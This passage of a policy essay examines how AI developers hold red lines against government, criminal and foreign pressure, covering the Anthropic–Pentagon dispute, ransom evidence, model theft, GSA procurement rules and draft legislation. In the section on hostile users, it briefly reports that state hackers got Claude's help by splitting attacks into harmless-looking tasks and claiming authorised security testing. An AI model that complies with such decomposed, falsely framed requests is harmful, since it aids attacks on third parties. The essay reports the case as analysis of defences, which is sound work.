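Outsiders can also mistake what a public promise covers. In January 2026 Anthropic published a "constitution" describing the values it wants Claude to have. Under it, Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. But as Abiri points out, the document covers only the company's general-access models, and Anthropic confirmed to TIME that models for the military would not necessarily be trained on it. Anthropic had therefore not promised that the constitution would protect people from a military Claude, and the limits that mattered in February were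 in a contract instead.

Amodei has since made a new promise, quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. When Anthropic listed its shares in November, he said that it would pace the training and deployment of its systems, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that they are safe, and that it "will not bend to either business or political pressure". The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, had read the company's prospectus as ruling out slowing down unilaterally. Both positions can hold only if Anthropic can be confident that its systems are safe at whatever speed the industry sets. Since Anthropic judges when it is confident, employees would struggle to show that it had broken the promise.

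A company can drop a pledge and still keep the practice. *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed in the same prospectus that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. In February, Anthropic gave up its obligation to pause, and outsiders lost the means to hold it to one.

### Employees, outside groups and customers

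Employees of OpenAI and Google, competitors that stood to gain from Anthropic's exclusion, were among the first to act. They signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's limits, and a group from the two companies filed a court brief in their personal capacities on 13 March, four days after Anthropic sued. In the California case, 38 people working on AI argued that the government's measures would chill professional debate about the technology's risks.

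Employees' support did not always constrain their own companies. Tillipman says it helped OpenAI get its March amendment. At Google, however, internal opposition did not stop the company's Pentagon deal.

The docket kept by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse lists fifteen outside briefs for Anthropic and one for the government, filed after the D.C. Circuit agreed to hear the case in full. Anthropic's supporters included 149 former judges, former secretaries of the armed services, Catholic theologians, the American Civil Liberties Union and the libertarian Cato Institute. The Nathan Cummings Foundation and several investor groups joined a business association's brief. The brief for the government came from a senior fellow at the America First Policy Institute.

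This count overstates the support for the red lines themselves. Many of these groups objected to how the government had punished a supplier. The technology trade associations, for example, told the California court that their members feared similar treatment "without any prior findings or process". A company can gain such allies whatever its limits are, and they have no reason to complain if it later drops those limits voluntarily, although the employees who signed the open letter do.

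The refusal was popular with consumers at first. Claude rose to first place among free apps in Apple's US store on the weekend after the directives, and some ChatGPT users joined a boycott. But a free download brings in no money unless the user later pays, and an app chart reflects only a few days of interest.

Businesses were more nervous. According to the District Court's ruling, over one hundred enterprise customers contacted Anthropic to express "deep fear, confusion, and doubt" about being associated with it, and investors raised similar concerns. Defence contractors began assessing their reliance on Claude, and many looked for ways to end it. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which was unrelated to weapons.

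### What the refusal cost

Anthropic estimated that the full penalties would cost it 50 to 100 percent of its defence-related revenue and billions of dollars in 2026. That would be a severe loss for a company that had taken in $2.5 billion in the first nine months of 2025.

Anthropic made the estimate while asking a court for help, so it had reason not to be conservative. Nobody has been able to check it, because the March injunction kept the penalties from taking full effect.

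The contract, worth at most $100 million a year, was a small part of what Anthropic stood to lose by refusing. When Anthropic signed it in July 2025, the company's revenue was about $2.3 billion a year at its first-half rate, so the contract could have added around 4%. By the time of the refusal, $100 million was about 0.5% of annual revenue.

Some of the harm fell on companies that had not refused anything. The trade associations described "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen, workflows thrown into disarray" among government contractors. Their members had to find out where Claude had contributed to their products, without clear guidance on what to do about it.

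Anthropic still considers the dispute a risk to its business. In its *Form S-1* (2026), the registration statement it filed on 26 October to sell shares to the public, the company warned of "significant reputational harm" from the dispute however the litigation ends, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. It also warned that customers might delay or abandon purchases or demand extra contractual protection. Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic’s Founders Slipped A Chilling Warning Into Their IPO Letter* (2026) adds that the company acknowledged it had already lost revenue by keeping its limits.

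### Why growth cannot be credited to the refusal

Anthropic's revenue grew rapidly in the same months. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports revenue of $33.2 billion for the nine months to 30 September 2026, about 13 times the figure a year earlier. *From record IPO to market surge* (Israel National News, 2026) puts third-quarter revenue at about $16.96 billion, up 47% on the previous quarter. Together, these figures imply revenue of about $11.5 billion in the second quarter and $4.7 billion in the first.

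| Quarter | Revenue | Dispute with the Pentagon |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | $1.3 billion | Agreement signed; demand made in the autumn |
| January–March 2026 | $4.7 billion | Refusal, directives and designations |
| April–June 2026 | $11.5 billion | Injunction in force; one designation stands |
| July–September 2026 | $17.0 billion | One ruling for Anthropic, one against |

Multiplying the quarterly figures by four gives yearly rates of $19 billion for the first quarter and $68 billion for the third. The third-quarter rate is consistent with the end-of-July rate that Reuters reported, citing a source, in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026).

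The company's revenue more than tripled between the third quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, but two-thirds of the latter quarter had passed before Amodei's public refusal. The timing doesn't support the conclusion that customers were rewarding the company for its principles.

Revenue growth also slowed, from about 140% in the second quarter to 47% in the third, although Anthropic held the same two limits throughout. thezvi blames the slowdown partly on the quality of Anthropic's models relative to those of rivals such as OpenAI, which had accepted the Pentagon's terms. If customers had been buying Claude mainly for Anthropic's principles, a better model from a competitor should have mattered less.

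Most of Anthropic's revenue growth came from existing customers. The Indian Express reports a net revenue retention rate of about 900%, meaning that a group of customers who spent $100 a year earlier now spends about $900. Total revenue grew around 13-fold, which suggests that existing customers account for roughly two-thirds of current revenue, though the two measures may not cover exactly the same sales. These customers had chosen Anthropic before the dispute became public, and a more ordinary explanation for their spending is Claude Code, the company's programming tool, which Israel National News names as a key driver of growth.

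More than 11,900 customers each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September, up from about 950 the year before. Some may have chosen Anthropic because it refused, and others may have stayed away for the same reason, but nobody has published a survey or comparison that shows how many did either.

The totals can't show that the refusal cost Anthropic nothing, either. If it cost $3 billion in those nine months, revenue would have been $36 billion without it rather than $33 billion, and the growth would have looked much the same. Other shocks make the refusal's effect even harder to isolate. In June the Commerce Department restricted exports of two Anthropic models, and the company switched them off for all customers until the restrictions ended.

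Anthropic's growth more plausibly contributed to its refusal than resulted from it. A company whose revenue is multiplying can turn down a customer that a struggling one would have to keep. This makes Anthropic a weaker model for smaller developers, and it leaves open what Anthropic would do if its revenue stopped growing.

Investors put $65 billion into Anthropic in late May at a valuation of $965 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November and raised $81.3 billion at $83 a share. *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (Stan, 2026) reported a first-day close of just over $97, on a day when American share indexes hit seven-month lows. Investors were pricing the whole company, including products unrelated to the Pentagon, so the share price is not a judgment of its red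 lines.

Anthropic's listing adds investors to the audience for its commitments. According to Freedom Bunker, the prospectus restates the bans on fully autonomous weapons and on "mass surveillance, including mass domestic surveillance", wording that no longer covers only Americans. American securities law lets investors sue over materially false statements in a prospectus. Anthropic can still change its policy, but it would be risky to quietly grant exceptions while the prospectus still states the bans.

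Shareholders who wanted the Pentagon's business back would have little power to make Anthropic change its limits. thezvi reads the prospectus as leaving the founders in control through a special share, and as letting founders and employees together overrule the trust that Anthropic set up to protect its mission. The trust could not stop founders and employees who agreed to loosen the limits, so the limits depend mostly on the founders, and on employees who would notice a change.

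## What changes when the demand comes from a criminal or a hostile state?

Anthropic could sue the Pentagon, and both sides had reasons to keep negotiating. A thief or a hostile intelligence service does not answer to courts in the developer's country and may never negotiate. The developer's options then depend on whether its opponent has stolen something, controls access to a market, or is using the service under a false name.

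### Extortion after a theft

In May 2026 a criminal group called TeamPCP offered to sell about 450 code repositories it had stolen from Mistral, a French AI developer. It asked for no more than $25,000, invited Mistral to bid, and threatened to publish everything if it found no buyer within a week, according to TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online*. Mistral confirmed the breach but said the attackers had not reached its core code, hosted services or user data.

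TeamPCP wanted money, and no extortionist is publicly known to have demanded that a developer drop a red line, perhaps because the demand would rarely get a thief anything useful. A thief who has copied a model's weights can run the model without the developer's permission. One who has only code or customer records could demand looser limits on the hosted service, but the developer could restore them later. The demand would make more sense from a hostile government that wanted to embarrass the developer or open its service to everyone.

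A contract does not bind a criminal or hostile state that steals a model, and technical safeguards have to work before the theft. In December 2026, the Financial Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI systems vulnerable to Chinese state hackers* reported that reviews had found the labs poorly protected against sophisticated attempts to steal model weights. Testers also got into Anthropic's internal Slack messages through flaws in other companies' software, according to thezvi's *AI #192*.

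After a theft, the developer relies mainly on its reputation. If criminals know that it never pays ransoms, they have less reason to steal from it. This follows from the theory of commitment, and researchers have tested a similar claim on kidnappings.

### Do kidnappers avoid countries that refuse to pay?

The American and British governments have long said that they make no concessions to terrorist kidnappers. Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, examined whether concessions lead to more kidnappings. They grouped countries by how often kidnappers had won concessions, and used a statistical model in which the underlying rate of kidnappings can jump at dates estimated from the data. Successful negotiations by kidnappers encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings in 2001–2013, depending on the group of countries, and 26% to 57% more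 over the whole period from 1978 to 2013. Sandler described the result as "trading one for one" (Horner, 2016, *Study says paying terrorist kidnappers doesn't pay off*).

Even the countries that refuse do not always refuse. Jenkins (2018), in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, a review for the research organisation RAND, gives the share of cases in which kidnappers won a concession:

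| Hostages from | 1978–2000 | 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| United Kingdom | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| European Union without the UK | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| Ten countries that reportedly pay | 20.2% | 23.8% |

The earlier American figure probably includes concessions by other governments, as well as the secret arms sales to Iran in the 1980s. After 2001, the study therefore compared countries where kidnappers succeeded about one time in ten with others where they succeeded about one time in four. If its result is right, an imperfect policy of refusal can still discourage kidnappers.

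By contrast, New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017) found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens taken hostage. The think tank compiled public records of 1,185 Westerners whom terrorist, militant and pirate groups took hostage between 2001 and 2016. The United States had the most hostages, 225, followed by Italy with 148, France with 143 and the United Kingdom with 137.

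Refusal also led to hostages' deaths. Jihadist groups freed 81% of their hostages from EU countries other than the UK, but only 25% of Americans and 33% of Britons. Part of that gap is probably due to the groups' hostility to the US and the UK, which were fighting wars against them.

Neither study settles the question. New America's totals do not account for how many citizens of each country the kidnappers could reach. The United States had far more people in Iraq and Afghanistan than Italy did, so 225 American hostages could be a low number or a high one. Jenkins points out that after 2001 al-Qaeda's kidnappers were active in former French North Africa, where Europeans were easier to find. Brandt and his colleagues estimate what would have happened under a different policy, but they have to assume that their model separates the effect of concessions from everything else that changed.

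A 2015 study from West Point, the US military academy, suggests both sides could be partly right. It found that jihadists mostly seized whoever was available, and that nationality mainly affected what happened to hostages afterwards. If so, a government can't protect its own citizens by refusing to pay, but one government's ransom payment can still finance the kidnapping of another's citizens. Jenkins also describes how, when Argentina's government refused to deal with urban guerrillas in the 1970s, they kidnapped company executives instead, and ransom demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. Early RAND research found that kidnapping declined when the authorities destroyed the groups responsible, whatever the policy on concessions.

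The evidence that paying encourages more kidnapping is therefore better than the evidence that refusing protects those who refuse. A large AI developer might benefit more from refusing than a government does, because an attacker who targets it by name can look up its record. But the theft from Mistral looks more like the opportunistic kidnappings. TeamPCP poisoned a widely used software package and collected passwords from developers who installed it. The same campaign compromised the devices of two OpenAI employees, according to the Russian news site CNews (*Хакеры взломали и украли коды двух крупных разработчиков ИИ*, 2026). A reputation for refusing would not have protected either company.

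### What ransomware victims get for their money

Cyber extortion is closer to a developer's situation, and its victims now pay much less often. Coveware, a firm that handles such cases for victims, reports that 19% of them paid in the second quarter of 2026, its lowest figure yet (*Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion*, Coveware by Veeam, 2026). The yearly average fell from about 77% in 2019 to 24% in 2025. When attackers had only stolen data, without encrypting the victim's files, 15% paid.

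The firm warns that its cases are not a representative sample and advises clients to plan on not paying. Victims whose files the attackers have encrypted have more to gain from paying, because they can immediately test the key they receive.

Ransomware attackers have not stopped, even though fewer victims pay. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* cites the analysis firm Chainalysis, which found that the share of victims who paid fell from 78.9% in 2022 to 28.8% in 2025. The number of attacks claimed by criminals still rose by 50% in 2025. The median payment rose by 368% to nearly $60,000, so total ransom revenue hardly changed. Criminals may be attacking more companies to make up for the refusals.

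A better reason to refuse is that paying often doesn't work. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) notes that a 2024 police raid on the LockBit gang revealed it had kept data it had promised paying victims it would delete. In June 2026, after someone reportedly paid for the deletion of data stolen from the software company Klue, a second criminal group turned out to have samples of it. A developer that dropped a red line to protect stolen files would face the same problem, because the thief would still have the files and could make another demand.

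Refusing can still be expensive. According to Coveware by Veeam, attackers hit two casino companies in 2023. One reportedly paid $15 million, and the other refused and lost an estimated $100 million during ten days of disruption. AI companies can now face the same choice over their models. Help Net Security's *JadePuffer returns with ransomware built to target AI models and infrastructure* (2026) describes a program that encrypts about 180 types of file, including saved models and training data. The researchers who found it advise companies to keep offline copies of their models. A developer with good copies can lose much less by refusing, which makes its refusal easier to believe.

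### When a government controls the market

A foreign government can make access to its market conditional on how a model behaves, as some already do. China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and ban content that incites people to overthrow the state. Services that could influence public opinion also need a security assessment. These rules require a developer to add refusals, which would not breach a red line on surveillance but could breach one on censorship.

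Governments can also set reasonable conditions on access. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and ChatGPT returned about a month later with more privacy controls and an age check. A developer that treated every such condition as extortion would be refusing to obey ordinary law. A condition threatens a red line when the government asks the developer to permit a use the developer has ruled out, such as tracking dissidents.

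A foreign government usually has less leverage over a developer than its own government does. It can close its own market to the developer and seize local assets, but it can't block sales elsewhere. Suppose one country provides 4% of a developer's revenue and demands an exception to a limit. Refusing costs the developer at most that 4%, plus its assets there. If the developer agrees, other governments will learn that the limit is negotiable. The developer can reduce the potential loss by keeping staff and data centres out of countries where it expects such a demand.

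The contract, technical control and reputation can all still help a developer hold its limits, but the contract is the weakest of the three. A government can change the law that governs the contract, or order a local partner to ignore it. Technical control is much stronger if the model runs on servers outside the country, because the developer can then withdraw the service. A government that insists on local hosting is also asking for that control. Reputation helps if employees and customers at home learn what the developer agreed to, so a developer that makes a special version for one country should publish how it differs. Israel's reported terms for Project Nimbus show that a friendly government can also obtain a contract that overrides its suppliers' usual limits.

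Anthropic has addressed part of this risk by restricting who can be a customer. It already barred use from certain countries, and in September 2025 it extended the ban to companies more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in those countries, wherever the subsidiaries operate. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) explains that authoritarian states can legally compel companies under their control to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, whatever the companies' staff would prefer. Such a customer's promise to respect limits on use is unreliable, because the state can order the customer to break it.

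The Decoder reported that the rule also covers Russia, Iran and North Korea, and called it a first for a major US AI company. It added that Chinese companies were using subsidiaries in Singapore to get around controls. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) put the revenue at stake in the hundreds of millions of dollars, more per year than the Pentagon agreement could have brought in.

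The ownership rule is easier to check than a ban on a purpose, though a hostile state could use a front company with other owners on paper. The rule also excludes harmless customers, such as a Chinese-owned games studio in Singapore. Anthropic benefits from it commercially, since one of its stated reasons for the rule is to stop competitors from using Claude to improve their own models. The rule is therefore weaker evidence that Anthropic acts on principle than a refusal without a commercial benefit would be.

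### A hostile user with an ordinary account

A state hacking group that signs up as an ordinary customer has no interest in negotiating, so a commitment not to concede has no effect on it. The usage policy gives the developer a reason to close the account, but the developer has nobody it can realistically sue. It has to rely on technical measures to notice the misuse and cut it off.

Developers have repeatedly closed accounts linked to state-backed groups. In February 2024 OpenAI, working with Microsoft, closed accounts linked to five state-affiliated groups from China, Iran, North Korea and Russia. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations, succeeding in a few cases. The hackers split the work into harmless-looking tasks and told the model they were doing authorised security testing.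 Anthropic closed their accounts over about ten days as it traced the operation.

Closing an account is a weak penalty if the user can easily get another. LB.ua's *FT* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times report, describes underground markets that sell access to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI at discounts of up to 97%. Some sellers promise a free replacement if the developer blocks the account. Identity checks are little use against stolen accounts because the real owners have already passed them, and closing a stolen account can lock out an innocent customer.

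Developers can still make misuse slower and less reliable. If a hacking operation takes two months and the developer finds each account within two days, the group has to change accounts about 30 times and may lose its working files each time. If detection takes a month, the group changes accounts once. Publishing reports on such cases can help other developers recognise the group when it moves to their products, though it won't shame an intelligence service.

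### Copies that no later limit can reach

Closing accounts stops hostile users only while they need the developer's service. LB.ua reports that Google's analysts found criminal and state-linked groups, including a Chinese cyber-espionage group, breaking into companies' cloud servers to run their own models there at the victims' expense. Developers cannot suspend models run this way.

A developer has no more control over a stolen model than over one with open weights, and the thief can likewise retrain it to remove its refusals. Theft is harder to prevent when customers run their own copies, because a thief could steal any of them.

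A rival can also copy much of what a model can do without obtaining its weights, by collecting its answers in bulk and training another model on them, a process called distillation. IBTimes UK's *US Names Six Chinese AI Firms* (2026) reports that in September 2026 US agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models on an industrial scale, possibly with their government's knowledge. A model trained this way has whatever limits its new owner chooses. The original developer can block further collection but can't recover the answers already collected.

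A developer therefore has to apply its red lines before it releases a model, by testing what the model can do without its refusals. If the model gives real help with making a nerve agent, the developer can keep the weights private and offer the model only as a hosted service.

That test works for weapons of mass destruction because few harmless users need the same knowledge, but not for mass surveillance, which relies on ordinary database skills. A developer that publishes the weights of any capable general model has therefore, in practice, given up a red line on surveillance.

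Keeping weights private also has drawbacks. Researchers and small companies lose the chance to study and adapt the model, and if a rival has already published an equally capable one, withholding it prevents little misuse. A developer that is unsure can host the model for some months and watch how people misuse it before deciding whether to publish. Meanwhile, it has to protect the weights from theft, because a hostile state that steals them can use the model whatever the developer decides.

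## Should the developer, the customer or the legislature draw the line?

An elected government has a real claim to set the terms on which a model runs, at least for its own armed forces. Its objection to supplier limits therefore deserves a fuller answer than that of a hacking group, which has no right to set those terms.

### The customer's case

In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues that a software company that decides which lawful operations its product may support takes part in decisions for which it will never answer. Voters can remove a government that fights badly or spies on them, but they can't remove the company's chief executive. Thayer writes for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that backed the government in the D.C. Circuit. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to one that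 becomes embedded in military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

Michael makes the same point by comparison with aircraft makers, who have no say in where their planes fly. Wei and Shu add that a supplier can shape a decision without giving anyone an order. They use the term "decision sovereignty" for a state's control over matters such as which outputs may inform which actions, when to change versions, and what the system refuses to do. An officer may approve every action and still lack this control, because the supplier's rules have already removed some of the options she would have considered, though her government is still legally accountable for the result.

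A limit can also harm troops in the middle of an operation, since its drafters can't foresee every situation. The Internet Governance Project, which thought Anthropic was within its rights to refuse, called the Pentagon's wish for flexibility in weapons understandable. By its account, autonomous detection and strike systems in Ukraine hit three to four times as many of their targets as other systems do, with fewer human losses. If so, a ban on such weapons would lead to more soldiers' deaths, a risk the supplier's staff don't share.

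The problem grows with the number of suppliers. A department that buys from seven developers could face seven lists of forbidden uses, and each developer can revise its own list. People who admire Anthropic's two limits might dislike another company's. A developer with large sales in China, for example, could rule out any work on the defence of Taiwan.

### The developer's answer

Anthropic's limits did not amount to a veto. Anthropic could not stop an operation, and the Pentagon could use another company's model for anything its terms forbade. The department also knew about the two limits as it came to depend on Claude, which weakens Thayer's complaint about embedding.

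Developers also know things about their models that customers don't. Aircraft makers publish limits on speed and load, and Amodei's objection to autonomous weapons was partly a similar warning about reliability. But an air force can exceed the limits in the manual and accept the risk, whereas a customer that breaks a contractual ban is in breach of the agreement. Unreliability by itself therefore justifies a warning and a refusal to accept liability, but the customer can fairly ask why it should justify a ban. The developer's best reply is that an unreliable weapon also endangers civilians, who have not accepted the risk.

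The Internet Governance Project also warns of automation bias, people's tendency to defer to a machine and stop checking its work. It cites police departments that relied too heavily on facial recognition and arrested the wrong people. Automation bias is a good reason to doubt that a human supervisor makes a weapon safe, but it is also an argument against uses that Anthropic permits, such as suggesting targets for an officer to approve.

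Suppliers have long restricted what the government may do with their products. TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), which three other associations joined, accused the Pentagon of turning a dispute over commercial terms into a security finding. The associations warned that technology companies would "rationally recalculate" whether government business was worth the risk. The comparison with ordinary commercial terms is limited, though, because most restrictions in a software licence protect the seller, for example by forbidding copying or capping liability. There is less precedent for limits on how an army fights, which protect other people.

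The developer has a stronger case on surveillance. The Internet Governance Project explains that agencies used to have more purchased data than they could analyse, and that AI removes this practical limit where the law sets none. The customer can answer that Congress should fill the gap, since a company has no better mandate than the public's representatives. The developer can reply that voters can't judge a classified programme they have never heard of, and that somebody has to decide what happens until Congress acts. If the developer argues this way, its limit is a stopgap, and it should be able to describe the law that would make the limit unnecessary.

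### Objections to both sides

Some critics dislike private control of any kind. In *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, Grogan (2026) sees the government resuming its historic role as gatekeeper of strategic technology, and recommends open weights as the way to do it. A government that holds a model's weights doesn't depend on the supplier's policies, finances or staff.

The Internet Governance Project objects more narrowly to the belief that engineers can build social controls into a model, calling technology "a crude instrument" for controlling moral behaviour because it lacks context. But it also wants companies to have a larger part in governing AI, since they understand their own systems best, and laws that protect them from retaliation when they refuse unreasonable demands. These views are compatible if companies write down and defend the limits and someone else enforces them.

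Others have reason to think two limits are too few. Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance protected Americans, so in the Pentagon's terms it did nothing for a foreign population. By Amodei's account, neither limit would have covered the strike on the school in Minab. The Internet Governance Project says the government plans to use AI through Palantir to track undocumented immigrants' locations and finances. The two limits would not have stopped this if the immigration agency used another company's model. A developer that fights in public for two limits may also lead people to assume that everything else is acceptable.

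### What the other suppliers accepted

OpenAI, Google and SpaceX agreed to work on the Pentagon's terms, and PYMNTS counted seven large AI companies with agreements after the dispute. Most of these contracts are unpublished, so outsiders can compare the suppliers only through company statements and press reports.

OpenAI kept the most protections, including its own technical safeguards and the surveillance wording it obtained in March. Google reportedly agreed to adjust its safety settings when the government asks, and its public commitments have been only general since February 2025. SpaceX's xAI had little to give up, because its 2025 terms had no category prohibiting weapons or surveillance.

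These agreements largely succeeded in replacing Claude for everyday classified work, but the National Security Agency still turned to Anthropic's Mythos for the newest capabilities.

It is harder to tell whether the agreements also made the two forbidden uses available to the Pentagon, because nobody outside it knows whether it has tried either one. On paper, OpenAI's terms would still obstruct the project to track 20 million Americans and would keep its models off a drone that works without a connection. But the Pentagon needs only one willing supplier with a good enough model, so the least restrictive of these suppliers determines what it can do.

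The switch also weakens the customer's argument about danger to troops. Wei and Shu propose that the military ask whether a mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy or withdrew. In February 2026 a mission that relied on Claude probably could not have continued, so a supplier's limit could have endangered an operation. By the autumn the Pentagon had several alternatives, and one company's refusal was an inconvenience.

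Using open-weight models, as Grogan recommends, would reduce the dependence further. But he notes that the leading open reasoning models in early 2026 came mostly from Chinese institutions, and the Pentagon would be slow to build those into its systems.

### The federal procurement clause

Hegseth's January memorandum bound only the Pentagon, but on 6 March, two days after Anthropic received notice of its designations, the General Services Administration (GSA) proposed similar terms for its own contracts. Contracting officers would have had to put its draft clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), into every contract for AI capabilities. The clause would have given the government a licence to use the system "for any lawful Government purpose" and prevailed over any conflicting terms of service. Under it, the system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or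 conduct analyses" on the basis of the supplier's "discretionary policies". Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* describes it as a reversal of the agency's decade-long effort to accommodate commercial software terms.

If a civilian agency had bought Claude on those terms and asked it to build the 20 million location histories, the clause would have overridden Anthropic's usage policy, and a refusal trained into the model would have put the contractor in breach. The draft therefore went further than the Pentagon's demand, which concerned permitted uses and did not expressly forbid the model to refuse.

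After industry objected, GSA removed both the "any lawful Government purpose" licence and the ban on policy-based refusals in its revised draft of 17 June, according to Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*. The new licence covered only the contract's purpose and scope of work, according to the law firm Wiley in *GSA Seeks Comment on Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026). PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, welcomed the narrower licence but still found parts of the clause unworkable for developers of open-weight models.

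GSA issued the final clause on 28 September, and it took effect on 19 October. It applies when an agency buys a product in which a language model is a material feature. The clause is a "deviation" from GSA's regulations, so it remains policy until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking with another round of public comment.

Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) reports that the clause still overrides all of a contractor's commercial agreements. A usage ban gives way only where it conflicts with the clause, so the harm to a red line depends on what the clause entitles the government to do. The March licence conflicted with every ban on a lawful use, whereas the June licence would conflict with a ban on surveillance only if surveillance was within the work the agency had ordered.

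The government keeps other leverage. It may suspend use of a model at any time, whereas the June draft tied suspension to unresolved performance problems, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. It may test models for "unsolicited ideological content", a phrase the clause leaves vague. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) quotes Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who called the final text a better balance but thought it left an official "a little bit of room" to try "to force the hand of a vendor".

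According to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*, the clause also requires suppliers to give the government reasonable means of "human oversight, intervention, and traceability", including a summary of the steps that a model records as it works. Such records could reveal misuse, but they go to the customer.

### What Congress has drafted

The legislation furthest along is part of the annual defence authorisation bill. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version on 10 June, with text on autonomous weapons based largely on a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. The committee's Republican majority accepted that text. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes it as largely endorsing lethal autonomous weapons while regulating them.

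The bill would write into law the requirement for "appropriate levels of human judgment", which now comes from a Pentagon directive. It would also specify that operators must be able to supervise a system, intervene and take manual control, and that the system must keep records of how it selected targets. The directive's review process would become law, so the Pentagon could no longer abolish it by rewriting its own policy. The bill would ban outright the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon".

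The 40 drones with one operator would probably still be legal, provided the operator could intervene and the drones passed testing. The quality of that testing is uncertain, because the bill gives the job to an office whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds.

The committee's text is less specific on domestic surveillance than the other Democratic proposals. Senators Adam Schiff and Elissa Slotkin each introduced a bill on military AI. Senator Mark Kelly introduced another with Representative Suhas Subramanyam, and the committee adopted substantial parts of it. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill of 2 June would go beyond the ban on nuclear launch decisions and forbid the use of AI in nuclear targeting, which neither of Anthropic's limits mentions.

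| Measure | Main text | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hegseth's memorandum, January | "Any lawful use" language in every Pentagon contract for AI services | Department policy; 180-day deadline passed in July |
| GSA clause, March draft | Licence "for any lawful Government purpose"; no refusals based on supplier policy | Replaced in June |
| GSA clause, final version | Prevails over conflicting supplier terms; government may suspend use at any time | In effect since 19 October; formal rulemaking to follow |
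| Senate defence bill, S.4784 | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" over force; no AI decision to launch a nuclear weapon | Approved in committee, 18–9; no vote by the full Senate |
| Separate Democratic bills | Various limits on military AI, some stricter on domestic surveillance | Lapse on 3 January 2027 unless passed |

The House passed its own defence bill, H.R.8800, by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July. Eight days earlier, a Senate motion to begin debate had failed because it won only 50 of the 60 votes it needed, with 46 against. In October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* urged Congress to include strong safeguards in the final bill. Staff of the two committees were negotiating a compromise in mid-November, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026). On 1 December, Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November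 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) described lawmakers still trying to add other provisions, such as tighter controls on chip exports.

If Congress does not finish by 3 January 2027, both bills expire and work starts again under the Democrats, who won both chambers in November. That might help supporters of stricter limits, since Reed is in line to chair the Senate committee and the more specific surveillance proposals came from his party. But the Democrats' majorities, at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, are well short of the two-thirds needed to override a Trump veto.

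### Could suppliers agree on a common limit?

If all the capable suppliers kept the same limit, the customer could not buy from a rival that sells without it, the option that defeated the developer in the earlier example. The Internet Governance Project similarly concludes from the dispute that a competitor can immediately undercut a company that stands alone.

American antitrust law makes such an agreement risky. Competing companies may each decide independently not to sell their products for some use. But Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and a good cause is unlikely to excuse one. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, decided in 1978, an engineers' association defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap work would endanger the public. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether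 competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

A later case, *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association*, involved a government customer. Lawyers who defended poor clients in Washington, D.C., jointly refused new cases until the city raised their fees. In 1990, the Court held that this boycott was illegal whatever its merits. Developers could argue that the lawyers wanted more money for themselves, while a shared ban on mass surveillance would earn its members nothing directly. A court might therefore examine the agreement's actual effects instead of condemning it automatically. The government would argue that the ban did benefit its members, because it protected each from losing business to the others.

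An agreement between two of the seven suppliers would probably restrain trade very little, but the customer could buy from the other five. An agreement among all seven would work much better but would be far more vulnerable to legal challenge. It would also strengthen the customer's democratic objection, because a whole industry would be refusing an elected government something the law allows.

The Pentagon can make the same demand of every supplier at once, since the federal government can't be sued under the Sherman Act, but suppliers risk antitrust liability if they agree on a response. They can jointly ask Congress for a law, because the Supreme Court has long protected joint lobbying, even for rules that reduce competition. The Defense Production Act also lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims, but that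 is little help to suppliers who want to restrain the same president's military.

### Would a statute hold better?

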